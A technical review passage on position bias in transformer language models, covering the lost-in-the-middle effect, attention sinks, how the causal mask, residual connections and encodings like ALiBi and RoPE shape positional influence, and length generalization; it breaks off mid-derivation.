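Language models often answer better when the relevant passage is at the start or end of a long input than when it is in the middle, which researchers call the lost-in-the-middle effect. Models also give a large share of attention to certain tokens, usually the first in the input, whatever their content. These tokens are called attention sinks. Theorists attribute the bias toward the start mainly to the causal mask, and the bias toward the end to residual connections and the positional encoding. How much the positional encoding contributes varies between schemes.

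### The lost-in-the-middle effect

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, one of which contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages a search system could find that did not contain it. They then changed only the position of the passage with the answer. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages.

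| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

With no passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage. Of the four models, only MPT-30B-Instruct, which uses ALiBi, did clearly better with the answer at the end than at the start. A distance penalty would have that effect, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute the result to the encoding. Llama 2 uses RoPE in all its sizes, yet the version with 7 billion parameters favored only the end, while those with 13 and 70 billion favored both the start and the end.

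The effect is much smaller in recent models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-passage test with 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still had a U-shaped curve, although a gap of 2 points is only about ten questions. The other passages were random, which makes the right one easier to spot, but Liu and colleagues had found the effect with random passages too, so this probably explains only part of the improvement.

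Accuracy on reasoning tasks can still vary widely with position. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a math problem among other text. When that text consisted of unanswered math questions, about 8,000 tokens in all, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 100% of the problems placed at the end and 68% of those placed in the middle. When the surrounding questions came with worked solutions, its accuracy fell by at most 4 points, even at 64,000 tokens. Each figure is based on 50 problems. A list of unanswered questions may also make it unclear which one the model should answer. In the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested first, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a neighboring question.

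Whether models do better with the start or the end of the input also varies. GPT-3.5-Turbo did best when the answer was at the start. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end, and often did better with the middle than with the start. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also describes the end as usually the stronger position in large models. A theory therefore has to explain why models favor both the start and the end, and why the balance between them can shift.

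### How the causal mask favors early tokens

Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, calculate how much each input token contributes to each output after many layers. They strip the transformer down to one attention head per layer, with no feed-forward networks and, at first, no positional encoding. If $A^{(t)}$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $t$, the cumulative influence of token $j$ on token $i$ is

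$$P_{ij} = \big(A^{(t)} A^{(t-1)} \cdots A^{(0)}\big)_{ij}.$$

Each row of $P$ adds up to 1, so its entries behave like probabilities. If a walker starts at token $i$ in the top layer and, at each layer, moves to a token chosen at random according to the attention weights, $P_{ij}$ is the chance that it ends at token $j$.

The causal mask lets the walker stay put or move back, but not forward, so at the first token it can only stay put. The softmax gives every visible token some weight, so the walker has a chance of reaching the first token at each layer, and with enough layers it almost certainly does. The first token is the only one from which information can reach all the others. Wu and colleagues call such a token a center node.

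They prove that the influence of every later token shrinks exponentially with depth:

$$P_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\big)^t \quad \text{for } j > 1,$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is a lower limit on the attention weights. The proof assumes that the query and key matrices stay bounded, which guarantees such a limit, and that the product of the value matrices does too.

A sliding window slows this collapse but doesn't change where it ends, because information from the first token can still travel forward one window at a time. If the mask instead makes the first $K$ tokens visible to every token, including each other, those $K$ tokens share the influence.

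### The competition in a four-token example

Suppose that four tokens all match each other equally well, so that only the mask and the encoding determine attention. Without an encoding, token 4 gives each token a weight of 1/4, token 3 gives 1/3 to each of the three it can see, token 2 gives 1/2 to each of two, and token 1 attends only to itself. After two layers, token 1 can reach token 4 by four routes, one through each token:

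$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 \approx 0.52.$$

Token 4 can reach itself by only one route, which contributes $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 \approx 0.06$.

Adding an ALiBi penalty with a slope of 0.69 halves a token's weight for each step back, so token 4's attention weights become 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. The table shows each token's influence on token 4.

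| Layers and encoding | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, no encoding | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers, no encoding | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| One layer, ALiBi | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Two layers, ALiBi | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The second layer nearly triples token 1's influence under ALiBi and halves token 4's, so the peak moves one place back. Wu and colleagues derive the general pattern. For a token $x$ places back, after $t+1$ layers and up to constant factors,

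$$P \approx \binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the routes that cover $x$ places in $t+1$ steps. Every route covers the same total distance and so incurs the same total penalty, $e^{-mx}$. More distant tokens have a larger penalty but also more routes. The two effects balance at about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m-1}.$$

In the example, $t=1$ and $e^m=2$, so the peak is one place back. With 32 layers, a slope of 1/2 puts the peak about 48 tokens back, and a slope of 1/256 puts it about 7,900 tokens back. These distances are rough because the formula omits constant factors and real ALiBi models mix steep and shallow heads in every layer.

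For RoPE, the slow-pair decay $e^{-cx^2\theta^2}$ replaces $e^{-mx}$. A faster rotation (a larger $\theta$) moves the peak closer, and more layers move it further back. The result covers only a slow pair whose queries and keys start out nearly aligned, so it does not apply to RoPE models in general.

Wu and colleagues tested these predictions on small attention-only networks. Each input had eight item-label pairs and a query item, and the network had to give the query's label. Although the right pair was equally likely to be in any position during training, deeper networks favored early pairs more strongly under every encoding. ALiBi's penalty reduced this preference much more than RoPE did.

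### Residual connections and the U-shaped profile

The predicted collapse onto the first token does not occur in real models with dozens of layers. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this to residual connections. Each layer adds the attention output to the token's existing vector, so much of the information stays where it was. They replace $A^{(t)}$ with

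$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t\,A^{(t)},$$

where $I$ leaves every token in place and $\lambda_t$ is the share contributed by attention. They estimate $\lambda_t$ from the lengths of the vectors in a trained model. If a vector of length 10 receives an attention update of length 2 at a right angle to it, for instance, the share is about 0.11.

In the four-token example without an encoding, setting $\lambda$ to 1/2 in both layers changes the influences to 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39. The mask and residual connections therefore produce a U shape without positional encoding. With the steep ALiBi penalty, the influences become 0.08, 0.13, 0.21 and 0.59, and the first token loses its advantage. An ALiBi head with a slope of 1/256 would barely change the U shape over such a short distance.

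Herasimchyk and colleagues prove three general results for a finite number of layers. Adding layers shifts influence toward early tokens. Lowering $\lambda_t$ shifts it toward late tokens, as does any positional encoding that adds a bonus for nearby tokens. The U shape depends on how these effects balance, so it is not guaranteed.

The proofs assume that later tokens attend to later positions. More precisely, for any cutoff $k$, a token must give the first $k$ positions at least as much total attention as any later token does. Attention averaged over heads and texts almost always met this condition, with violations in at most one in a million comparisons for ALiBi models and about 0.4% for RoPE models. Individual heads may not meet it, since an induction head can attend far back at one token and nearby at the next.

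For infinitely many layers, the predicted collapse becomes one of two outcomes:

- If the sum of all $\lambda_t$ is finite, as with $\lambda_t = 1/t^2$, every token keeps some influence on its own output.
- If the sum is infinite, influence collapses onto the first token. This happens even if $\lambda_t$ is always 0.01, so a residual connection delays the collapse but cannot prevent it unless the attention shares shrink fast enough.

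This theorem requires bounded query and key matrices, value matrices that do not amplify the vectors too much, and a bounded range of positional penalties. Real models have finitely many layers, so the theorem cannot be used to determine which case they belong to. Its useful lesson for them is that total mixing matters more than the number of layers alone.

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on ten pretrained models, five with ALiBi and five with RoPE or a RoPE hybrid. They measured each input token's influence by how much small changes to its vector changed the probability of the predicted next token. The error is the average distance that the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the input length. It averaged 0.09 over 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections.

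The ALiBi results are more impressive because the researchers removed all content from the attention scores. The mask, the fixed slopes and the measured values of $\lambda_t$ were enough to predict the profile of MPT-30B with an error of 0.02. For RoPE, removing content would also remove the positional signal, so they used average attention patterns from the trained models. Because those patterns include any positional biases learned from the data, the good fit cannot show that the architecture alone produces the profile.

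The theory predicts how much each position influences a model's output, not whether the output is correct. A model may respond strongly to a passage and still answer wrongly. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to the lost-in-the-middle effect for later work, and their main measurements used inputs of only 256 tokens.

### Whether the encoding causes attention sinks

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) counts a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of later tokens' attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B had a sink on 64-token passages of ordinary text, and 91% did on random tokens.

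The softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to 1, so excess weight must still go to some token, and sink tokens receive it. Their value vectors are unusually short, so attending to them adds little to the head's output. A sink at the start of a text therefore does not mean that the model makes good use of the opening words.

Gu and colleagues tested the role of positional encoding by training small models of about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, changing only the encoding between models.

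| Encoding | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| Sinusoidal absolute | 32.7% | 3.74 |
| Learned absolute | 33.1% | 3.79 |
| T5-style relative | 35.5% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 20.8% | 3.71 |
| RoPE | 18.2% | 3.73 |

Every model developed sinks, including the one with no positional encoding, so sinks don't require any particular encoding. The encoding may still affect how common they are, since the absolute schemes produced over 1.5 times as many sink heads as RoPE. The T5-style model trained poorly and is hard to compare with the others.

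Changing the softmax had a much larger effect. In models with 1 billion parameters, Gu and colleagues replaced it with a function that scores each token separately, without forcing the weights to add up to 1. The share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. When they gave each head in the small models an extra learned key with a value of zero, the sink moved entirely from the first token to that key.

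These results explain why heads need a sink, but not why it is usually the first token. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the first token's role as a center node. Their theory fits two of Gu and colleagues' findings. First, sliding-window models have a sink at the start of the whole text rather than of each window. Second, when the mask makes an opening block visible to every token, the sink still falls on a single token, which can be any token in the block. However, the theorem does not by itself explain the sink, because cumulative influence is different from attention in a single head. In the four-token example without an encoding, token 1 has 52% of the influence on token 4 after two layers, even though token 4 never gives it more than 25% of its attention.

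Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, offer a more direct explanation. They intervened in five pretrained RoPE models as the models processed 64-token texts without the usual opening marker. First they replaced the position ID of the first token's key with a random later one. The share of heads with a sink at the first token fell only from 92% to 91% in Llama 3.2 3B, and it did not fall much in the other four models.

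They then imitated what the causal mask does to the first token by forcing the token at position 16 to attend only to itself. The share of heads with a sink there rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2 7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Doing this in only the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect. Kiya and colleagues argue that such a token stands out because its attention output is its own value vector, while other tokens receive a mixture of value vectors.

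Inputs that repeat one token support this explanation and show where the encoding does matter. With a relative encoding or none, every position in such an input receives the same average of identical values, so nothing distinguishes the first token. Gu and colleagues found that the sink disappeared completely in Llama and Mistral models but remained in 62% of heads in GPT-2 XL, whose absolute position vectors still mark the first token. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that the sink also disappears in BLOOM, which uses ALiBi.

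The token's identity also matters. When Kiya and colleagues moved the opening marker to position 16, it became a sink there, but in Llama 3.2 3B the new first token was also a sink. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) found that the sink depended more strongly on the marker, moving with it and vanishing when a rare token replaced the marker. Models seem to differ in how much the sink depends on the marker. In Mistral, only 17% of heads kept a sink at the first position after the marker was moved.

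The title of Kiya and colleagues' paper goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because they changed only the first token's key and tested only RoPE models. RoPE can affect a sink after it has formed. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) found that attention to the sink falls to zero beyond the training length with RoPE but stays stable without it. Raising the RoPE base may also create extra sinks elsewhere, although *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found none in CodeLlama, which has a very large base. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) observed sinks that move around the text in models that use RoPE but have no causal mask, which fits the view that the mask, more than RoPE, keeps the sink at the start.

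### The shares of the mask, the encoding and the training data

The causal mask is probably the main cause of the bias toward early tokens, which appears without any positional encoding and grows with depth, though none of this work measures how much each cause contributes. The encoding has a smaller and more variable effect. A steep ALiBi penalty can cancel the bias, while slowly rotating RoPE pairs weaken it slightly. Residual connections favor recent tokens under any encoding.

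Training data can strengthen or override these tendencies. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on data in which the right pair was always first or last. Networks with sinusoidal encoding or RoPE learned to favor both ends and did worse in the middle. A NoPE network with a causal mask learned to favor only the start. So an encoding can help a model learn the biases in its data, as well as adding its own.

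In these networks, the U-shaped accuracy curve appeared only when the training data favored both ends, whereas Herasimchyk and colleagues derive a U-shaped influence profile from the architecture. Both results can hold, because a model can learn to pick the correct passage even if its architecture initially gives that passage less influence. A model can also develop a positional preference when its training data have none. According to Kiya and colleagues, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained GPT-2 and Llama variants on artificial memory tasks and found that a uniform demand for long-term recall produced a preference for early items.

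The small gaps in recent models suggest that training and scale can overcome much of the architectural bias. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by only 2.7 points across positions in English. Li and colleagues found that accuracy became even more uniform when DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering, although this changes neither the mask nor the encoding. A theory of architecture can therefore predict which positions start with an advantage, but not how much accuracy a trained model will lose at other positions.

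## Small models trained from scratch

Wang and Sato's theory predicts that relative encoding helps a model learn induction heads. Researchers test such predictions by training small models that differ only in their encoding. In the most direct comparison, absolute encoding did better than RoPE and ALiBi. This result probably conflicts with the theory less than it seems to, because the relative encoding in the theory gives attention heads a signal that RoPE lacks.

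### Learning the labels of new classes

In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) gave two-layer transformers eight item-label pairs followed by one more item, whose label the model had to predict. The items were random vectors from up to several thousand classes, and each class had one of 32 labels. A model could solve the task by memorizing the label of every class or by finding the matching item in the context and copying its label.

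After training, the researchers tested in-weights learning with familiar classes, leaving the query's class out of the context so that the model could answer only from memory. They tested in-context learning with either new classes, where memory was useless, or familiar classes with shuffled labels, where it was misleading. In-context accuracy is the average of these last two tests.

Whether a model memorizes or learns in context depends on the training data. Huang and colleagues measure the complexity of the data as $K\sqrt{B}$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $B$ is the number of times each class in a context appears there. The complexity is 8,192 for 8,192 classes that appear once each, and 4,096 for 2,048 classes that appear four times each. More classes make memorization harder, and higher complexity favored in-context learning under every encoding.

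The researchers trained every model until it stopped improving and averaged the results over five runs. Absolute encoding gave the highest in-context accuracy in most settings. A model that combined absolute encoding with RoPE came next, followed by RoPE and ALiBi, which had similar accuracy. All four did worse as the number of pairs in the context grew. The differences between them were considerably smaller on complex data, and with eight pairs all four could reach nearly perfect accuracy.

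So RoPE meant that in-context learning required more complex data, but did not prevent it. An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Towards understanding multimodal in-context learning*, made the stronger claim that RoPE actively harms in-context learning. The 2026 paper still concludes that RoPE "universally suppresses" it, which is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores on complex data.

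Competition between memorizing and copying would explain this pattern. Both reduce the training error, so once the model learns one, little error remains to train the other. An encoding that makes the copying circuit harder to learn therefore matters most when memorization is easy.

### Measuring the two heads

Huang and colleagues also scored the two heads of the induction circuit. The previous-token score is the average attention from each token to the one just before it. The induction score is the average attention from the final item to the labels of matching examples. Absolute encoding produced a clear previous-token head in the first layer and a clear induction head in the second. Both patterns were weaker with RoPE and ALiBi, to a similar degree.

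Across many trained models, in-context accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the first-layer previous-token score and at 0.61 with the second-layer induction score. Removing heads confirmed that the models rely on the circuit. In a version of the task with two types of item vector, standing in for text and images, accuracy fell from 97% to 20% without the previous-token head and to 6%, about chance for 16 labels, without the induction head.

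The previous-token score may exaggerate RoPE's weakness. The circuit only needs each label to attend to the item before it, but the score also counts attention from each item to the preceding label. A head that attends to the previous token only from labels could provide everything the circuit needs and still score about 0.5. But RoPE also lowered accuracy, so the scoring method cannot fully explain its weakness.

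### Varying the strength of the encoding

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of one kind of positional encoding in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*. They trained five versions of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on Wikipedia text. Each version multiplied its learned position vectors by a different factor before adding them to the word vectors. A factor of 0 removed the positional encoding.

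They then gave each model a list of 500 common tokens in random order, followed by the same list. The induction score here is the share of a head's total attention that goes from each repeated token to the token that followed it in the first list. The recency slope measures how much attention rises toward the end of the first list, excluding the 50 positions on either side of the match. Both are averages over the heads the researchers counted as induction heads.

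| Factor | Induction score | Recency slope | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0.0034 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.0024 | 0.0029 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 0.0038 | 0.0045 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.0055 | 0.0053 | 13 |

Before training, the average score was 0.0007, the same as perfectly even attention would give. After training, the model without positional encoding scored barely above this baseline, while doubling the encoding raised the score to about eight times the baseline.

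The dip at 0.5 probably reflects how the researchers counted heads. They included any head whose attention peaked one place after the match, however weakly, and the model at 0.5 had many weak heads. Multiplying the average score by the number of heads gives totals of 0.006, 0.015, 0.048, 0.057 and 0.072, which rise with the factor.

Perplexity, however, stayed between 19.7 and 19.8 for all five models. As in Haviv and colleagues' experiments, average prediction error barely reflected how the models handled position. The six induction heads in the model without positional encoding had no recency slope, but a few of its other heads weakly favored recent tokens, perhaps because of the causal mask.

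The factor changes how fast the position vectors learn as well as how strong the positional signal is. With a larger factor, the same change to a position vector has a larger effect on the model. The training text mattered more than the factor. With a factor of 1, the average induction score after 1,000 training steps was 0.0012 on the Wikipedia text and 0.03 on a much larger sample of web pages.

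A study of human reading suggests that models trained with ALiBi keep its bias toward recent tokens rather than learning to work around it. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (Clark, Oh and Schuler, 2024) compares human reading times with language models' estimates of how unexpected each word is. The estimates from a model trained with ALiBi matched reading times better than those from a standard transformer. This evidence is indirect because the study compares reading times with the models' predictions, not with their attention.

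### Positional and symbolic heads under RoPE

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, studied how a RoPE model learns heads that follow position and heads that follow content, the two kinds that an induction circuit combines. They trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer on two puzzles with the same structure:

- In the number puzzle, the last token tells the model how many places to go back. It may find another number there and have to jump again, up to four times, until it reaches a letter.
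- In the letter puzzle, most tokens are pairs of letters, and the second letter of a pair matches the first letter of the next one to find. From "KG" the model goes to "GD", then to a pair that starts with "D", until it reaches a pair that contains a number.

They classified the heads using a measure from *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) that involves shuffling the input tokens. A positional head keeps attending to the same positions, while a symbolic head's attention moves with the tokens. The earlier paper proves that a head can't be both unless it spreads its attention evenly, as every head in the new model did before training.

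The model reached its best accuracy on each puzzle only after its heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The letter puzzle needed only symbolic heads. The number puzzle needed positional heads to make the jumps and symbolic heads to carry the answer to the last layer. The model learned one-jump number puzzles first, then two, three and four, as more positional heads formed. On the letter puzzle, it learned all four lengths at almost the same time, because each depended on a late-forming symbolic head in the last layer.

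Urrutia and colleagues then worked out how a single RoPE head with one pair of coordinates could perform each kind of step. For a jump, all keys point in the same direction, and the query for "go back 3" starts at an angle that lines up with the key three places back. For a letter match, each letter has its own direction, and the pair rotates slowly so that distance hardly disturbs the match. They call the largest possible gap between the best and second-best attention scores the discrepancy, and prove that for inputs of length $n$ it is at most

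$$\Delta_{\text{jump}} \le \min\!\left\{1-\cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{match}} \le 1-\cos(\omega - n\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the rotation per token and $\omega$ is the angle between neighboring letters. The first limit shrinks because $n$ positions have to share one circle, so some of them end up close together. A pair that turns 0.8 radians per token, for instance, is back almost exactly where it started after 55 tokens. The second limit shrinks only as far as the slow rotation blurs the letters. With no rotation, as in NoPE, it does not shrink at all.

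In the second layer of the trained models, typical rotation speeds are 0.8 for jumps and 0.0027 for matches. With these speeds and eight letters, the limits at length 16 are 0.077 for jumps and 0.26 for matches. At length 100, they fall to 0.002 and 0.13.

The trained models differed in the same direction. Adding extra tokens at the start of the input left the answer and the path to it unchanged. With these tokens, accuracy on the letter puzzle stayed above 90% up to length 850, or 53 times the original length. On the number puzzle, the model could hardly handle longer inputs. But the formula does not predict the actual lengths. It puts the discrepancy for letter matches at zero near length 291, where the trained model still did well, probably because real heads combine many rotation speeds.

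With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed a similar gap on one-jump versions of the puzzles. At length 100, all three scored below 10% on the number puzzle and above 65% on the letter puzzle. This is weak evidence about RoPE, since counting back dozens of places in a single step may be hard under any encoding.

### Why theory and experiment disagree

The experiments of Wang and Sato and of Huang and colleagues differ in several ways that could account for their opposite results.

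| | Wang and Sato | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 128 or 256 characters | 17 tokens in the standard setting |
| Relative encoding | A separate vector for each distance, added to the key | RoPE or ALiBi |
| Token that looks back | Familiar character | Familiar label |
| Token it has to find | Familiar character | New item, in the test with new classes |
| Training | One gradient step in the proof, 1,000 steps in the experiment | Until the model stopped improving |

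The short context removes most of the disadvantage that absolute encoding should have in theory. With eight pairs, the model only has to learn eight links, from each label's position to the one before it, and every training sequence trains all of them. In Wang and Sato's absolute model, not every sequence trained the late links. But the short context does not explain why RoPE did worse, and absolute encoding kept its lead in most of the longer contexts that Huang and colleagues tried.

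In the task of Huang and colleagues, the token that attends to earlier ones is one of the 32 familiar labels, and the new token is the item that the attention head has to find. New items are a problem for RoPE in particular. Wang and Sato found that their relative encoding fails when the attending token is new, so their finding does not directly explain this problem.

This makes the kind of relative encoding the most likely explanation. In Wang and Sato's scheme, part of the key depends only on distance, so a head can attend to the previous token regardless of its content. RoPE only rotates a key computed from the token's content. The items in Huang and colleagues' task are random vectors centered on zero, so for every item that gets a score of +3 at distance 1, its equally likely negative gets −3. A single first-layer RoPE head therefore can't reliably favor the previous item unless the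 model adds a constant to its keys. Several heads could each cover different items, which might explain both the blurred patterns and the eventual success on complex data.

Barbero and colleagues proved that a RoPE head can select the previous token almost exactly, and a RoPE model learned precise jumps in the number puzzle. It therefore seems too broad to suggest, as Huang and colleagues do, that RoPE lacks the discrete cues to distance that absolute encoding provides. The keys in the number puzzle model pointed in nearly the same direction, as Cheng and colleagues also found in the slash heads of language models. RoPE appears to need similar keys to select tokens by distance, and random items do not provide them.

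ALiBi has a different weakness. Its slopes are fixed, so training cannot sharpen its preference for nearer items. Even with the steepest standard slope of 1/2 and all attention to labels suppressed, the item one place back gets only 2.7 times the weight of an equally well-matched item three places back.

The difference in training length is harder to judge. The theory describes which links form fastest at the start of training, while Huang and colleagues measured the result at the end, after memorization had competed with copying, so an encoding could do well by one measure and badly by the other.

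Huang and colleagues did not run the experiments that would separate these explanations, such as training Wang and Sato's encoding on the item-label task or adding the same constant vector to every item. Adding the vector should help RoPE if the lack of similar keys is the problem.

### From two layers to large models

Huang and colleagues used small models, so they could change only the encoding and keep the data and the rest of the model the same, which is rarely possible with large language models. Their result therefore shows that the choice of encoding can determine whether a model copies from its context or relies on memory.

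It does not show how large the effect is in a model trained on ordinary text. Words are not random vectors centered on zero, and a large model has many layers and heads that could form a previous-token circuit. Huang and colleagues found such a circuit in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a text-and-image model that uses RoPE. On a two-choice task, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, removing the model's five strongest previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 74% to 65%, and removing its five strongest induction heads lowered it to 58%. RoPE evidently did not stop this model from learning the circuit, but there is no version with absolute encoding to compare it with.

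Trends in these small models may not hold for large language models. In the task with one type of item, larger models relied more on memorization when the training data stayed the same, yet large language models are much better at in-context learning than small ones. Ordinary text is probably varied enough to make copying from the context worthwhile even for a very large model. In the small experiments, varied data also closed most of the gap between RoPE and absolute encoding.

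## Tests on inputs longer than the training length

Length generalization means keeping accuracy on inputs longer than those seen in training. Developers want it because attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of the training texts roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. No positional encoding provides it reliably. A model may accurately predict ordinary text well beyond its training length but still fail to find a fact far back in the same text. The best encoding depends largely on how far back the needed token is.

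### Early results for ALiBi and NoPE

Press and colleagues designed ALiBi for long inputs. In 2021 they trained otherwise identical models on Wikipedia text and measured perplexity on longer and longer inputs. After training on 512-token inputs, the sinusoidal model kept improving for only 20 extra tokens, the RoPE model for 200, and a model with T5's learned distance bias for 600. ALiBi did best at about twice the training length and still performed well at 10,000 tokens. An ALiBi model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 1,024-token inputs, matched a sinusoidal model trained on 2,048-token inputs when both were tested at 2,048 tokens.

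These results don't show that ALiBi models used the additional text. Press and colleagues normally cut the test text into separate segments, and the first tokens of each segment have almost no context. Longer segments mean fewer such tokens. Suppose a model can use only the last 1,024 tokens. In segments of 1,024 tokens, predictions have about 512 tokens of context on average. In segments of 2,048 tokens, predictions in the second half have the full 1,024, so the average rises to about 768. Perplexity therefore improves even though the model ignores everything more than 1,024 tokens back.

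Retrieval tests check directly whether a model can use distant text. In passkey retrieval, the prompt gives a password, then filler sentences, then asks for the password. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the password is somewhere inside a real document. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to BLOOM 560M, Falcon-RW 7B and MPT 7B, three ALiBi models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. At distances between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the models scored between 0.21 and 0.51 on passkeys and between 0.05 and 0.10 on needles, where 1 means perfect accuracy at every distance. Even their perplexity rose sharply from about 1.5 times the training length, a much shorter length than the 2021 results suggested.

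Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) reached a different ranking in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*. They trained models of about 100 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, such as addition and copying, and tested them on longer problems. NoPE (no positional encoding) matched or beat the other four schemes, which included ALiBi and RoPE. Later experiments show that the order changes easily with the task, so both rankings are now mainly of historical interest.

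### Why the ranking depends on distance

In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of up to 500. They recorded the length up to which each classifier made no mistakes and averaged it over 15 training runs. For RoPE, they repeated this with seven bases.

RoPE did better than NoPE at six of the seven bases when the answer depended on the last letter. When it depended on the first letter, NoPE was perfect up to an average length of 470, and RoPE up to between 147 and 403, depending on the base. In a third task, the model had to determine whether "a" was ever followed directly by "b", which requires both a local comparison and a search of the whole string. NoPE reached an average length of 93 on this task, and RoPE between 46 and 62.

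A NoPE model can find the first letter by its content, because the causal mask distinguishes that letter from the others and a later layer can attend to it at any distance. RoPE rotates the queries and keys, which disturbs this match as the distance grows. To find the last letter, a model must favor the nearest position, and RoPE can express that preference directly.

RoPE's advantage on nearby letters also has a limit, because the right distance becomes harder to single out as the input grows, as in Urrutia and colleagues' analysis of jumps. Jerad and colleagues prove that a RoPE head can pick out a fixed offset up to a length that depends on the size of its scores and the precision of the arithmetic.

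The original base of 10,000 gave RoPE its worst average on both the first-letter and last-letter tasks, so RoPE cannot be ranked fairly as a single method. Neither NoPE nor ordinary RoPE at any base solved another task, deciding whether a string has an even number of letters. A version of RoPE whose rotations repeat exactly after a fixed number of tokens solved it at every length up to 500. Jerad and colleagues rotated all coordinates in these experiments, but they conjecture that partial RoPE and hybrids of RoPE and NoPE would handle distant tokens better without losing the local advantage.

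### How attention spreads out over long inputs

Removing positional encoding does not stop softmax from diluting attention as the input grows. A token that scores 10 points above every other receives 99.7% of the attention in an input of 64 tokens but only 25% in one of 65,536. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove that softmax attention approaches an even spread as the input grows if the scores stay within fixed limits.

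ALiBi escapes this theorem because its penalty has no limit. If all tokens match equally well, the unnormalized weights in a head with slope $m$ add up to at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} e^{-mk} = \frac{1}{1-e^{-m}},$$

which is about 2.5 for a slope of 1/2 and 257 for a slope of 1/256. However long the input is, a nearby token competes with the equivalent of at most 257 others. With a lead of 10 points, it keeps almost 99% of the attention. But a token 10,000 places back has a penalty of 39 points even in the shallowest head, and the same lead leaves it with less than a trillionth. ALiBi can therefore outperform NoPE and RoPE by a wide margin when the needed tokens are nearby and fail when they are distant.

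Vasylenko and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that gives exactly zero weight to tokens whose scores fall below a threshold and adjusts the scores to the length of the input. On associative recall, where a model has to look up the values that belong to given keys, their model trained on 64-token inputs reached 95.3% accuracy at about 65,000 tokens. Every attention function they compared, including the softmax, did better with a combination of NoPE and ALiBi. Length generalization in these experiments depended on both the encoding and the attention function.

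### The distance at which ALiBi's weights become zero

In steep heads, ALiBi's penalty soon makes weights too small for computer arithmetic to represent. They then become zero, which programmers call underflow. Suppose the exponential $e^x$ becomes zero when $x$ falls to a threshold $\tau$. A token at distance $D$ with content score $\varepsilon$ has a total score of $\varepsilon - mD$, so its weight becomes zero when

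$$\varepsilon - mD \le \tau, \qquad \text{or} \qquad D \ge \frac{\varepsilon-\tau}{m}.$$

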